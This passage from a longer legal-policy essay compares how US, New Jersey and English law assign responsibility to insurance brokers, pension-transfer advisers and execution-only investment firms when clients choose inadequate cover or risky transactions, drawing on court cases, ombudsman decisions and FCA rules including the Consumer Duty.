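### Why courts protect the agent

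Bellacosa reasoned in *Murphy* that customers are better placed than agents to know what assets they have to protect. They are, but choosing a limit also requires some idea of what a serious accident or a long closure costs, which the agent is more likely to know. Voss, for example, knew her sales figures but needed Convertino to turn them into an amount of insurance.

Another concern is that agents would become insurers of last resort. Smith observed that agents earn modest commissions, while insurers collect premiums for taking on the risk. Murphy wanted Kuhn to cover a loss of more than $200,000, which must have been many times what Kuhn earned from the policy. This difference is a good reason not to make agents pay whenever insurance falls short, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to warn, because an agent can perform that duty by saying that the limit looks low and quoting the price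 of a higher one. A customer who then declines the higher limit bears any uncovered loss.

In *Nelson v. Davidson* (1990), Wisconsin's highest court held that, without special circumstances, an agent need not tell drivers about cover for accidents in which the other party has too little insurance. The court raised the problem of hindsight. As a Wisconsin court later explained in *Meyer v. Norgaard*, if agents had this duty, customers could in effect insure themselves after a loss by saying that they would have bought more cover if the agent had offered it. Once a loss exceeds the limit, the limit looks too low, and the customer no longer has to weigh the extra premium against other uses for the money. The appeals court in Kwiatkowski's case had a similar worry about investors.

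I think hindsight is the best of these reasons, but it is a problem of proof that courts can deal with by asking for evidence from before the loss. Voss testified that she had questioned the $75,000 limit three years before the first leak, while Murphy had no comparable evidence.

The rule also gives agents a reason to say little. Kuhn won without a trial because he never discussed the limits, while CH Insurance had to face a trial because Convertino had worked out a figure and stood by it. *Duty of Insurance Agents*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, argues that the courts' conflicting approaches have given agents little incentive to provide advice that customers need, and that customers have gone without it.

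### New Jersey's higher standard

The New York judges thought that insurance customers, unlike the clients of a doctor or lawyer, are not at a serious disadvantage when they question the person serving them. New Jersey's courts disagree. In *Benjamin Aden v. Robert F. Fortsh* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2001), Aden, a retired man, had bought a condominium for $48,000 and asked Fortsh, his broker since about 1979, to insure it. The policy covered only $1,000 of damage to the interior structure. After a fire in 1996, Aden had to pay about $20,000 for repairs.

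Aden testified that he had asked for the equivalent of a homeowner's policy. Fortsh testified that Aden had wanted the minimum and that he had told Aden to check what the building's own insurance covered. But Fortsh had left the box for interior cover blank on the application and had never looked at the building's policy himself. Aden paid a premium of $98 a year, and an expert put the cost of full $48,000 cover at $296. The jury found for Aden, and with interest the judgment came to $20,877.

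Fortsh argued that the jury should have been allowed to reduce the damages because Aden had not read his policy until after the fire. The court rejected this argument by four votes to three, saying that "it is the broker, not the insured, who is the expert". It treated the broker as a fiduciary with a duty to use reasonable skill in advising the client. A broker can still argue that the client's failure to read the policy was the only real cause of the loss, but the jury had already rejected that argument from Fortsh. Verniero (2001) dissented in *Aden v. Fortsh*, objecting that the decision excused customers from reading even a one- or two-page summary of their cover. The objection is fair for the amount of cover, which is usually a single number, but weaker for exclusions in the small print.

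Law360's *Clarity Over Insurance Broker Liability Comes To NY, NJ* (2014), written by lawyers who act for policyholders, describes two later appeal decisions that show how far the New Jersey rule goes. In one, *Huggins*, a homeowner asked for the most inclusive cover available and mentioned that the house had a sump pump, which removes water from a basement. The pump later failed, causing a $35,000 loss that the policy did not cover. The insurer's sales agent said he had offered the extra cover but had lost his notes. The court sent the case to trial even though she had never asked for that cover by name. A New York court that insisted on a specific request might well have dismissed the case.

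In *Duffy*, the customer insisted on a policy that would not raise her premium. The policy provided $150,000 of cover, and when the house burned down, the damage came to $460,000. The broker was not liable, because the customer had wanted to keep the price down and the policy clearly stated the amount of cover. So even in New Jersey, a customer who chooses cheap insurance generally bears any loss above the policy limit.

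### What English brokers must find out and explain

English courts expect more by default. In the High Court case *Dunlop Haywards (DHL) Ltd & Ors v Barbon Insurance Group Ltd* (2009), a property group had asked its broker to renew insurance that covered its valuation work. The broker obtained a policy limited to property management and failed to point out the change. Mr Justice Hamblen said that clients can generally expect an insurance broker, among other things, to take care in identifying their needs, obtaining insurance that meets them and explaining its terms.

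Hamblen derived these duties from every agent's duty to use reasonable skill and care. American agency law imposes the same general duty, but the two countries' courts differ on what a competent insurance broker does. Hamblen looked to industry codes and regulators' rules, which told brokers to ask about clients' circumstances and give them enough information to make an informed decision. Bellacosa did not regard insurance agents as professional advisers.

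The client's instructions can still narrow the broker's duty. Fenchurch Law's *Broker Negligence on BI Policy Advice* gives the example of a broker told to insure a racehorse against death only, who need not suggest theft cover. But if the client asks for suitable cover against a general type of risk, the broker must consider what could go wrong.

The same commentary describes *Infinity Reliance v Heath Crawford* (2023), in which an online seller of personalised baby gifts lost the use of its warehouse in a fire. Infinity had insured £24.9 million of gross profit over two years, but the correct figure was about £33 million. Its finance director assumed that the insurer would pay any loss below the limit in full. But the policy applied a rule called "average", which reduces every claim in proportion to the underinsurance. If a business insures £1 million of profit when it should have insured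 £2 million, the insurer pays half of any loss.

Heath Crawford, the broker, had given Infinity a guide to calculating the figure, but the guide did not match the policy's definition of profit. The broker had also failed to recommend "declaration-linked" cover, under which the insurer later adjusts the premium to reflect actual profits and does not apply average. The broker replied that Infinity had rejected this type of cover in 2018 because it wanted a fixed premium.

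The judge, Paul Stanley KC, accepted that a broker cannot force a client to buy cover it does not want, even if the client's preference is foolish. But the broker had never made sure that Infinity understood what it was giving up. The broker should also have raised the choice again at later renewals, especially once the pandemic had made online sales hard to predict. The guide warned about average, and the finance director had read the warning but did not know what the term meant. According to *An insurance broker's standard of care* (Healey, 2023), the judge said that clients could not be expected to follow "breadcrumbs scattered through the documents".

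Edwin Coe's *Infinity Reliance Limited (trading as My 1st Years) v Heath Crawford Limited*, by the solicitors who acted for Infinity, gives the main sums:

- Infinity's loss was £12.17 million and the insurer paid £9.25 million, leaving a shortfall of £2.92 million.
- The judge took off 20%, or about £0.58 million, because Infinity had been careless too. It had added an arbitrary 10% for growth instead of making a proper forecast.
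- That leaves about £2.34 million, the sum that The Insurer's *UK broker Heath Crawford ordered to pay £2.34mn in damages for negligence* reports.

Infinity might have faced a similar reduction in New Jersey. *Aden* protects a client who fails to spot the broker's mistake, but allows a reduction if the client fails to provide information the broker needs.

The judge also dealt with hindsight by finding that Infinity would have bought declaration-linked cover in 2020 if the broker had explained its advantages. A customer who would have refused the better policy anyway should not recover its value.

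English brokers can still follow instructions they disagree with. In *Hamsard v AE Insurance Brokers* (2024), a company director short of cash repeatedly told the broker to reduce the insurance on an industrial site, from £6.7 million to about £1.2 million. The broker advised that cover should reflect the rebuilding cost but made the reductions, according to HSF Kramer's *Policyholder fails to prove broker negligence claim*. The company later sued for about £2.6 million over other matters, including missing cover for lost rent and accidental damage, but its claim failed. The broker had asked whether the company still needed cover for lost rent, and the director's reply implied that it did not.

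## Pension savers who reject their adviser's advice

An English insurance broker who disagrees with a client can say so and then do as the client asks. UK law requires savers to take regulated advice before they exchange a defined benefit pension worth more than £30,000 for a pot of money. The saver can reject that advice, and the adviser must then decide whether to help with a plan they have just advised against.

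### What the saver gives up

A defined benefit (DB) pension pays a guaranteed income for life. The amount depends on the saver's salary and years with the employer, and it usually rises with inflation. The employer backs the pension, and if the employer becomes insolvent, the Pension Protection Fund covers the benefits up to certain limits. A defined contribution (DC) pension is a pot of invested money, and the saver's income depends on how much is paid in and how the investments perform.

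DB savers who have not started drawing their pension can usually exchange it for a lump sum, called the transfer value, which goes into a DC pension. They can then take part of it as tax-free cash, typically from age 55, and choose when to draw the rest. They cannot reverse the exchange, and they take on the risks of poor investment returns and of outliving the money.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5274595*, a 2025 decision on a complaint, gives the figures for a saver known as Mr B. In 2021 he was 54, and a former employer's scheme had promised him £4,175 a year from age 65, broadly rising with inflation. His wife would get half if he died first. His adviser compared this with what the scheme would pay him to leave:

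- Buying similar benefits elsewhere would cost £149,000.
- The scheme's transfer value was £67,643.
- The gap was £81,357, so the transfer value would buy only about 45% of the pension he was giving up.

The £149,000 is the price of an annuity, an insurance product that pays a guaranteed income for life. Someone who keeps the money invested might end up with more than an annuity would pay, or with much less. A seriously ill saver may have good reason to transfer, because they may not live long enough to collect much income. But The Pensions Regulator's *DB to DC transfers and conversions* (2015), guidance for trustees of DB schemes, takes the view that most members would probably be better off staying.

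### Advice that savers must take but need not follow

In 2015 the government gave defined contribution savers much more freedom over how they use their pots, which made transfers out of defined benefit schemes more tempting. Section 48 of the *Pension Schemes Act 2015* therefore requires the trustees of a defined benefit scheme to check that a member has received independent advice from an authorised adviser before a transfer. Members with benefits worth £30,000 or less are exempt.

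The trustees check only that the member took advice. The Pensions Regulator says they should not ask what the adviser recommended, and that it is not their role to stop members from making choices the trustees consider inappropriate. A member who applies at least a year before the scheme's normal pension age generally has a statutory right to transfer, whatever the adviser said.

Under *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, an adviser should start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable, and recommend one only with clear evidence that it is in the client's best interests, after considering other ways to achieve what the client wants. The FCA proposed dropping this assumption but decided to keep it, as MoneyAge's *U-turn as FCA decides to keep DB transfer ‘unsuitable’ starting point* reported.

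No such rule protects customers who want to spend their household savings on options. They can lose everything without speaking to an adviser. Under the pension rule, savers must pay a fee and spend some time, but they still make the decision. That seems reasonable for a choice that people make once, cannot undo and have little experience of.

### The insistent-client guidance

The regulator calls a saver who rejects the recommendation and asks the adviser to arrange the transfer anyway an "insistent client". The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) sets out how a firm can help such a client and still meet its duties to treat the client fairly. In outline:

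1. The firm gives the client a personal recommendation.
2. The client decides to do something different and wants the firm to arrange it.
3. The firm explains that it has not recommended the transaction, why not, and what the risks are, in terms the client can understand.
4. The client acknowledges that the transaction goes against the recommendation and is at his or her own request. Where possible, this should be in the client's own words.
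5. If the firm gives further advice on the client's plan, such as which DC pension to use, it makes clear that this advice is separate and does not change its original conclusion.
6. The firm keeps records of the advice, its communications with the client and the acknowledgement.

A written explanation in the client's own words can reveal a misunderstanding that a ticked box would not, provided that someone at the firm checks for one. The signed acknowledgement is evidence of what the client understood, but it does not prevent a later complaint.

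The client can also take the plan to a different firm. Under the FCA's transfer rules, a firm that arranges a transfer without advising on it must find out what the adviser recommended. If the advice was not to transfer, the firm must warn the client and ask whether he or she understands the consequences. If the client does not understand, the firm must refuse and send the client back to the adviser for an explanation. This is stricter than anything American courts have required of stockbrokers who only take orders. A client who understands the consequences can still go ahead, even if the plan is bad.

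### Two clients of the same firm

Mr B later complained that he had never really been an insistent client, as did Mr W in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5346311*. Harbour Rock Capital was responsible for the advice in both cases. The same ombudsman decided both in 2025, upholding Mr W's complaint and rejecting Mr B's.

| | Mr W (upheld) | Mr B (rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of the advice | 2018 | 2021 |
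| Initial transfer value | £143,673 | £67,643 |
| Knowledge of pensions | Very limited | Understood how his scheme worked, and had already approached other advisers about transferring |
| Alternatives the firm offered | None, except not transferring | Cashing in a smaller DC pension, worth about £29,000 |
| Time from first recommendation to signing as an insistent client | 4 days | 18 days |

Mr W was 54, lived in rented accommodation and had almost no savings. He wanted money to help his son and go on holiday. The firm sent him a page-and-a-half letter recommending that he stay in his scheme. In the same letter, it told him he could take £35,918 in cash if he became an insistent client, and it enclosed the forms and a prepaid envelope. The full report on whether a transfer suited him arrived after he had signed.

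The firm then telephoned Mr W for what the caller described as a "quick five-minute chat" to check his understanding. Mr W mentioned that he had another pension from 17 years' service, which might have provided the cash he wanted. The caller, who was not a qualified adviser, offered to send him more forms. The firm never presented the option of drawing his existing pension early, which would have given him a lump sum of almost £22,000 without a transfer.

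The ombudsman noticed that £35,918 was the maximum Mr W could take tax-free, a quarter of the transfer value. He concluded that the firm had fitted Mr W's wishes to the transfer instead of finding out how much money Mr W needed. The firm charged £8,638 for its advice, about 6% of the transfer value, and would earn 1% a year for managing the remaining money.

The FCA uses the phrase "papering exercise" for insistent-client paperwork that does not reflect what really happened, and the ombudsman thought the phrase fitted this case. He found that Mr W would probably have stayed in his scheme with proper advice. The firm had to calculate the cost of putting Mr W in the position he would have been in if he had stayed, and pay him up to £195,000.

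The firm in Mr B's case also made mistakes. Its first report raised the idea of insisting before he did, and its staff did little to challenge his belief that his old scheme was too inflexible. But the firm showed him that he could pay his debts and raise a deposit for a home from his smaller pension. He wrote that he wanted "full control" of his money and repeated on the phone that he wanted to go ahead. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, better advice would not have changed his mind. The Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion about further warnings to Kwiatkowski.

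Mr B's persistence might instead suggest that he had not taken the advice in, because he said he needed cash and continued to insist on a transfer after learning that he could get the cash without one. His earlier visits to other advisers are better evidence that he knew what he wanted than either his persistence or a form the firm drafted, because the firm could not have prompted those visits. Voss's early questions about her insurance limit were likewise stronger evidence than a claim made after the loss.

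### The British Steel transfers

Most of the harm from pension transfers came from advisers who recommended them. In 2017 British Steel restructured its pension scheme, and about 7,700 members transferred out after taking advice. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) estimates that 46% of the advice was unsuitable. The regulator elsewhere called that rate "exceptionally high". Its assumed rate for defined benefit transfer advice in general was just over 30%.

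Many steelworkers did not know that their advice had been poor or felt awkward about complaining, so in 2022 the FCA announced a scheme that required firms to review their own advice. The firms judged the advice unsuitable in 1,079 cases and suitable in 1,073, and lacked the information to decide another 34. The share they judged unsuitable, 49%, is close to the regulator's estimate. This makes the estimate more credible, because firms that admitted to bad advice might have to pay compensation.

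By 2024 at least 1,870 former members had received offers of redress, which the FCA puts at £106 million or more. About 70% of that came from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays when a firm has failed and is funded by other financial firms.

Another 1,744 members had received unsuitable advice but no offer of money, because the calculations showed no loss. The loss is the cost of buying the pension the saver gave up, minus the current value of the saver's DC pot. If the pension would cost £300,000 to buy and the pot holds £250,000, the saver is owed £50,000. If annuity prices then fall and the same pension costs £240,000, the saver is owed nothing.

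Annuity prices fell because interest rates rose. A promise of £1,000 in ten years costs about £905 to fund at 1% annual interest, but only £614 at 5%. Members who had claimed from the compensation scheme before the review began received an average of about £55,000, compared with about £24,000 for those who received offers under it. The method is consistent, and the FCA says a court would probably calculate damages in a similar way. But a "no loss" result describes the position on only one date, and those savers still bear the investment risk they should never have taken on.

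### The ban on fees that depend on a transfer

Many advisers had charged "contingent" fees, which clients paid only if they transferred. This created a conflict of interest, because an adviser could earn several thousand pounds if the client transferred and nothing if the client stayed. The FCA found that advisers had recommended a transfer to 69% of clients between April 2015 and September 2018, although it believed most clients would be better off staying.

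Pensions Age's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* also reports that 68% of clients transferred at firms that charged contingent fees, compared with 28% at other firms. This does not prove that the fees caused the transfers, because people who had already decided to transfer may have preferred firms that charged them only if they transferred.

Since 1 October 2020, firms have had to charge the same whether or not the client transfers, except for clients in certain personal circumstances. The FCA also introduced "abridged advice", a shorter, cheaper service, but clients cannot use it alone to transfer.

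*Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, by the FCA economists Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025), reports that the number of people taking full transfer advice fell from about 59,000 in the year before the ban to about 9,000 in 2023/24, and that transfers fell from about 32,000 to 4,000. Higher interest rates probably explain much of the later decline, because they reduced the transfer values that schemes offered. The economists estimated that the ban led 195 firms to stop giving transfer advice by September 2022, but some of their other models showed no significant effect.

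The average fee for a client whom the adviser recommended to transfer was about £6,900 just before the ban and £7,100 two years later, though it fell after allowing for inflation. The FCA had expected fees to fall by £2,500 to £3,500 for clients who transferred. The ban removed a clear reason to give bad advice, but the economists did not measure whether advice had improved, because they thought that would be too costly. They saw no sign that firms were using the insistent-client process to get round the new rules.

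It also changed what savers pay when the adviser recommends against a transfer. Previously, many paid nothing in that case, and the clients who transferred in effect covered the cost. Now they pay the full fee, and the adviser may then refuse to arrange the transfer.

### When nobody will arrange the transfer

Some advisers refuse on principle to arrange a transfer they have advised against. The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for advisers, believes its members should refuse, because arranging the transfer would help bring about an unsuitable result. An agent who has agreed only to advise can refuse without disobeying the client, but a firm that has also agreed to carry out the transfer may not be able to. Godfrey, in *Insistent client DB transfer ends in FOS complaint against Chase de Vere*, describes a firm that could not complete an insistent client's transfer, although its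 contract set a fee of £3,230 for advice and implementation. The ombudsman service upheld the complaint against the firm.

An adviser who refuses also runs little risk, whereas one who helps a determined client may face a complaint years later and have to prove that the client was as determined as Mr B. According to Bridger and colleagues, firms giving transfer advice typically paid about £20,000 for insurance against claims in early 2019 and £50,000 in September 2022.

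Pension providers can also refuse to accept the money. WealthBriefing's *When customers refuse to follow compliant personal recommendations* reported, before the FCA finalised its 2018 guidance, that many providers would not accept a transfer unless an adviser had recommended it. The saver's old scheme may have to release the money, but the saver still needs a new scheme that will accept it.

The Complaints Commissioner (2025), who reviews complaints about the FCA, considered the case of a saver who had paid about £4,000 for advice and was told not to transfer his pension. By his account, most providers wanted a positive recommendation, and the only adviser he found who would act for insistent clients required a transfer of at least £250,000. One provider agreed to take his pension but cancelled after more than six months, on the day his transfer value expired, wrongly saying that FCA guidance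 required a recommendation to transfer.

The FCA replied that accepting a transfer against advice is generally a commercial decision for the provider. It said its rules address the worry about harming clients by requiring firms to check that the client understands the risks. It had already told advisers that it was good practice to say at the start whether they would act for an insistent client. That helps savers choose an adviser, but it doesn't help if every provider then turns them away. The Commissioner found that the FCA had not answered the claim that the system was broken robustly enough, and asked it to investigate whether insistent clients were suffering harm.

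The evidence that savers cannot transfer is mostly anecdotal, and some of those whom firms turn away will be better off. But Parliament required savers to take advice and left the decision to them. If every firm insists on a positive recommendation, the adviser in effect has a veto. Each firm's caution is understandable, especially after decisions like Mr W's, in which many signed forms did not protect the firm. A provider that has asked the required questions and received clear answers has much less reason to refuse.

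## Execution-only investing and the UK Consumer Duty

An execution-only service lets customers open an account online and buy shares or bet on the oil price without speaking to anyone, although a saver who wants to give up a large defined benefit pension must take advice first. The customer's protection depends mainly on who chose the investment and how complicated it is.

### Three levels of protection

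UK and EU investment rules are still very similar because both come from an EU directive, MiFID II. As FD Capital's *Appropriateness Assessments Under MiFID II* explains, firms must check suitability when they advise customers or manage their money.

If a customer chooses a complex product without advice, the firm applies an appropriateness test. The firm asks about the customer's knowledge and experience to find out whether they can understand the risks. It does not have to ask whether the customer can afford to lose the money.

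For simple products, such as listed shares and ordinary investment funds, the firm can skip even the appropriateness test. Article 25 of the directive allows this only if the client took the initiative and the firm clearly told the client, for which a standard warning is enough, that it does not have to assess appropriateness and that the client therefore lacks that protection.

| Service | What the firm must check | What this means for the household savings |
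| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice or management | Finances, aims, tolerance for risk and knowledge | A recommendation to spend them on short-dated options would almost certainly fail |
| Complex product, no advice | Knowledge and experience | An experienced options trader can pass, even if losing the money would be a disaster |
| Simple product, at the customer's own initiative | Nothing, once it has given the warning | The customer can put everything into one company's shares |

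A product's complexity is only a rough guide to its risk. A customer can put their savings into shares in one struggling company without any check, but must take a test before putting £50 into options. The test also does not cover the customer's finances, which American brokers must ask about before they approve an options account.

### Customers who fail the test

Under the FCA's *COBS 10A.3 Warning the client* (2018), a firm that considers a product inappropriate for a customer must warn the customer. If the customer gives too little information, the firm must warn that it cannot tell whether the product is appropriate. Both warnings can be standard text. If the customer still wants to trade, the firm decides whether to allow it, "having regard to the circumstances".

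This is more lenient than the rule for pension transfers, under which a firm must turn away a client who does not understand the consequences. A standard warning may not help much, because someone who fails the test has shown that they may not understand the product.

The test need not be demanding. *Day v Forex Capital Markets* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Walker Morris, describes how a successful businessman lost more than £1.8 million in 70 days by betting early in the pandemic that oil prices would rise. He used contracts for difference (CFDs), which the FCA describes as a way to bet on the price of an asset without owning it. When he opened the account, he chose his answers from drop-down menus. The online form included two warnings that 69.66% of the broker's retail accounts lost money on CFDs.

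Day complained that the firm had not quizzed him or asked about his education. It had also not asked whether he had ever been bankrupt. He had been, and the firm's own policy treated a past bankruptcy as a reason for an extra warning. The High Court rejected his claim because the firm could infer from his long record of high-risk trading that he understood the risks. Breaking its own policy did not matter as long as the firm had gathered enough information.

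The court added that Day would have carried on trading even if he had failed the test and received a warning. The firm would not have had to stop him, because he understood the risks and was not vulnerable. It also did not have to repeat the test when he deposited more money, because the size of his deposits had nothing to do with his knowledge.

Like Kwiatkowski, Day knew what he was doing, so the result is fair. The reasoning is less reassuring for a customer who passes the firm's test because of a few small, lucky bets. The firm need not test that customer again, even if they later deposit the household savings.

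### Adams and the storage units

Russell Adams, a lorry driver with a pension worth about £52,000, had even less protection than Day, because his contract with Carey, a UK pension provider, gave Carey no part in judging his investment (*Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions LLP*, Court of Appeal, 2021). In 2012 Adams needed cash to pay a debt and answered an advertisement about releasing money from pensions. It led him to CLP, a broker in Spain that was not authorised to give financial advice in the UK. CLP persuaded him to move his pension to Carey and use it to buy leases on storage units in Blackburn called "storepods". He would get about £4,000 in cash.

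Carey stated in its forms that it acted on an execution-only basis, gave no advice and took no responsibility for whether the plan suited Adams. Adams signed a statement that the investment was "High Risk and/or Speculative". He also falsely confirmed that nobody was paying him to invest. Carey spent £52,500 of Adams's pension on the leases. By January 2017 they were worth £15,000, a fall of about 71%.

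In *Russell Adams v Options SIPP UK LLP*, Adams sued Carey, which later changed its name to Options, under an FCA rule that requires firms to act "honestly, fairly and professionally in accordance with the best interests of its client". Judge Dight held in the High Court that what the rule required depended on the role the parties had agreed. To decide whether storepods suited Adams, Carey would have had to investigate his finances, have the units valued and weigh the risks for him, and the contract did not give it that role.

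On appeal, Adams's lawyers argued that the best-interests rule required Carey to check both CLP and the storepods. The Court of Appeal refused to consider this argument because it differed radically from the case they had brought at trial. It also declined the FCA's invitation to comment on what the rule means for such firms. The law firm Burges Salmon (2021) correctly concluded that Dight's ruling "remains good law", but it is a single trial judge's ruling, and the appeal judges neither approved nor rejected it.

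Adams nevertheless won under section 27 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Advising on pensions without authorisation is a crime in the UK. Under that section, if an authorised firm gains a customer through someone else's unauthorised advice, the customer can usually undo the agreement, recover the money and get compensation for any loss.

Carey argued that CLP had advised only on storepods, which the Act did not regulate. Lord Justice Newey replied that Adams could follow that advice only by leaving his old pension and joining Carey's, and that the Act regulated both steps. CLP had also filled in most of Carey's application form for Adams.

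The court could still have let Carey keep the money if that was just and equitable. Carey pointed out that it had not known CLP was breaking the law, and that Adams had misled it about the cash. Newey refused, partly because the Act is meant to protect consumers "from their own folly". About 580 of Carey's clients had bought storepods in six months, and he found it hard to believe that so many people had thought of the idea by themselves.

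The timing of Adams's transfer also counted against Carey. On 25 May 2012 Carey stopped working with CLP after discovering that CLP was promising clients cash and that the regulator had published a warning about one of the people running CLP. Carey then went ahead with Adams's transfer, apparently asking for his pension money the next day. Newey thought Carey could have refused to continue, or at least discussed the position with Adams.

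Section 27 itself imposes no duty to warn. But Carey knew why it had dropped CLP, and Adams may well not have known. A solicitor in that position would normally have had to tell the client. Lady Justice Andrews said that an execution-only contract "will only go so far" to protect a firm that accepts business from companies like CLP.

### What the Consumer Duty adds

Since July 2023 financial firms have had to meet a broader standard, the Consumer Duty, when they deal with retail customers, who are mostly ordinary individuals. The FCA set out its expectations in *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022). Firms must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", and three general rules explain what this means:

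- **Good faith.** A firm must deal honestly and openly. It may not exploit customers' ignorance or predictable mistakes, for example by burying a serious risk on a web page that few people read.
- **Foreseeable harm.** A firm must avoid causing harm that a prudent firm would have expected, whether by acting or by failing to act.
- **Financial objectives.** A firm must help customers pursue their aims. An execution-only firm can usually assume that the customer's aim is simply to use and enjoy the product.

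More detailed rules cover product design, price, customer understanding and customer support. A firm must decide which customers a product is for and check whether it is reaching them. A trading platform can therefore no longer treat each order as an isolated event. If thousands of beginners are losing money on a product designed for experts, the platform has to respond, even if nobody encouraged them to buy it.

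The FCA also set limits on the Duty, which does not require execution-only firms to give advice and does not create a fiduciary duty where none existed. A firm need not protect a customer from investment losses if it reasonably believes the customer understood and accepted the risk. Firms also need not interfere in ordinary transactions. For example, a bank does not have to interrupt a debit card purchase to mention that a credit card would give more protection.

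Customers remain responsible for their choices. But the FCA says they can take responsibility only if firms give them products that meet their needs and information they can understand. It declined to set one standard of responsibility for everybody, because people differ in their financial knowledge, confidence and ability to absorb a loss.

A firm does not have to stop a customer who insists on something the firm considers harmful, but it "should take steps to ensure that customers understand the risks". The guidance uses "should" for what a firm ought to consider in order to comply and "must" for binding rules. Firms therefore have some freedom in how they warn customers, but a firm that saw the danger and said nothing would struggle to show that it had tried to avoid foreseeable harm.

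The FCA suggests "positive friction" for complex, high-risk products, such as making online customers watch a video about the risks before they trade. A UK broker that receives the order to spend the household savings on options therefore has good reason to slow the customer down and explain that they could lose the whole sum in a month. It can then place the trade. Black and Gross wanted something similar for American investors.

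### Firms that sell contracts for difference

Contracts for difference (CFDs) are a hard test of this approach, because most customers lose money on them and some want to trade them regardless of what the firm says. In *Multi-firm review of contracts for difference providers’ provision of price and value* (2025), the FCA examined about a quarter of the UK's CFD providers. It remained concerned that firms were selling CFDs to people who did not fully understand them.

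Some firms had made the appropriateness test harder since the Duty began by asking more questions, raising the pass mark, changing the questions for retakes, or limiting attempts. Many had also stopped accepting "persistent clients", the FCA's term for people who fail the test but still want to trade. The Duty does not require a firm to refuse these clients, as long as it helps them understand the consequences. Some firms that accepted them treated them as potentially vulnerable from the start and monitored them more closely.

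Other firms set "wealth bars", minimum levels of salary and savings that applied even to people who passed the test. These address affordability, which the test leaves out, but they are imprecise because a rich customer can still bet too much and a poorer one may want to risk only £100. Monitoring deposits is more precise because it can show when a customer starts putting in more than they said they had.

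Some firms had changed little or nothing, and some had identified few or no vulnerable customers. The FCA suggested that such firms review whether their checks worked.

It also criticised overnight charges, which customers pay for keeping a bet open. If a customer deposits £1,000 for a CFD on £5,000 of shares, and the firm charges 8% a year on the full £5,000, a year costs £400, or 40% of the deposit. Firms usually showed the cost in pounds or as a daily rate, which would be about 0.02% in this example. Some customers also held equal bets in both directions on the same asset. They could neither gain nor lose from price changes, but firms charged them on both bets.

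Fixed limits protect even customers who ignore every warning. The rules limit how much retail customers can borrow to trade contracts for difference (CFDs) and prevent them from losing more than they have put in. In October 2025 the FCA estimated that these protections stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake, and are worth between £267 million and £451 million.

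Customers lose these protections if they become "professional clients", a category meant for experienced investors. The FCA warned that some firms were pressing people to claim that status. The Duty does not cover customers who choose to be professional clients, but it covers how a firm classifies them, so a firm that encourages the switch simply to avoid protecting the customer is in breach.

The FCA was also worried about social media promoters. The law firm TLW Solicitors (2025) reports one case in which more than 90,000 people lost around £75 million, or roughly £830 each. A warning on the trading platform may come too late for someone who already trusts a promoter.

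### How the FCA enforces the Duty

Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty itself. Adams and Day could bring their claims because they relied on older conduct rules. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority publishes final rules* explains that private claims are usually available for breaches of the FCA's rules but not of its broad Principles. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA confirms final rules for new Consumer Duty* (2022), the FCA left open the possibility of allowing private claims for breach of the Duty later. For now, a customer can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA expects firms to apply the ombudsman's past decisions to similar complaints and pay any compensation promptly.

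The regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. In *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), it reported 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty, up from six in the previous edition. It had also ordered about 30 outside expert reviews that referred to the Duty. Across all its supervision, it had intervened 382 times in the previous financial year, with actions ranging from a conversation to formal restrictions on a business.

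Six of the 11 investigations concern insurance, and most of the rest involve fees, misleading promotions or sales tactics. As the FCA describes them, none concerns a firm that warned a customer properly and then carried out a ruinous order. The FCA has so far concentrated on firms that mislead or overcharge customers, which fits its position that customers may make their own mistakes.

One FCA intervention involved facts similar to the Adams case. A CFD platform was accepting customers from two unauthorised companies that had the same controllers as the platform. The two companies sold training and software that misled people about how much they could earn. After the FCA raised concerns about good faith, the platform stopped accepting customers from them. This intervention could protect people who had not yet invested, whereas Adams had to fight for six years to recover money already lost.

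The FCA has also moved against CFD firms that misuse their UK authorisation. Its September announcement, *Twenty-four CFD firms closing in crackdown on misuse of UK authorisation* (2026), says that 21 firms have closed since 2025. Professional Adviser's *FCA looks to reduce Consumer Duty wholesale and non-UK burden* (2026) reports FCA proposals to reduce the Duty's demands on wholesale firms and to exclude most business with customers outside the UK.

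### Targeted support

A firm helping an execution-only customer has to avoid giving regulated advice by accident. In *Adams*, Newey agreed with earlier judges that plain facts are not normally advice, but that "any element of comparison or evaluation or persuasion" probably is. A platform that tells a customer a particular fund would suit them better than the shares they are about to buy may be giving advice without the required permission or checks. That risk is not a good reason to leave out warnings, because a firm can state that an option may expire worthless without recommending anything.

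Since 6 April 2026 firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which falls between execution-only service and full advice. Under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), they can make suggestions designed for groups of people with similar characteristics. A&O Shearman's *Cheat sheet—FCA’s new targeted support regime summary* (2025) sets out the steps, to which an invented example is added here:

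1. The firm identifies a situation in which people may need help, such as keeping large sums in cash for many years.
2. It defines a group of people in that situation, perhaps those with no expensive debts and enough cash for emergencies.
3. It prepares a suggestion for the whole group, such as moving some of the cash into a diversified fund.
4. It checks that a particular customer belongs to the group, and then makes the suggestion.

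The firm does not have to carry out the usual individual suitability assessment or keep checking whether the suggestion still fits. But A&O Shearman's *FCA PS25/22 FCA’s new targeted support regime snapshot* notes that a firm should not make a suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, something that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable. If the customer mentions needing the cash for a house next month, the firm should not suggest the fund.

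The safeguard depends on what the firm finds out. TLT's *FCA’s guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design consideration for firms* explains that firms need to collect only the information that targeted support requires, though more complex situations usually require more detail. A firm that asks few questions will discover few reasons not to proceed. Full advice would catch more of these problems, but it costs more, and many people never take it.

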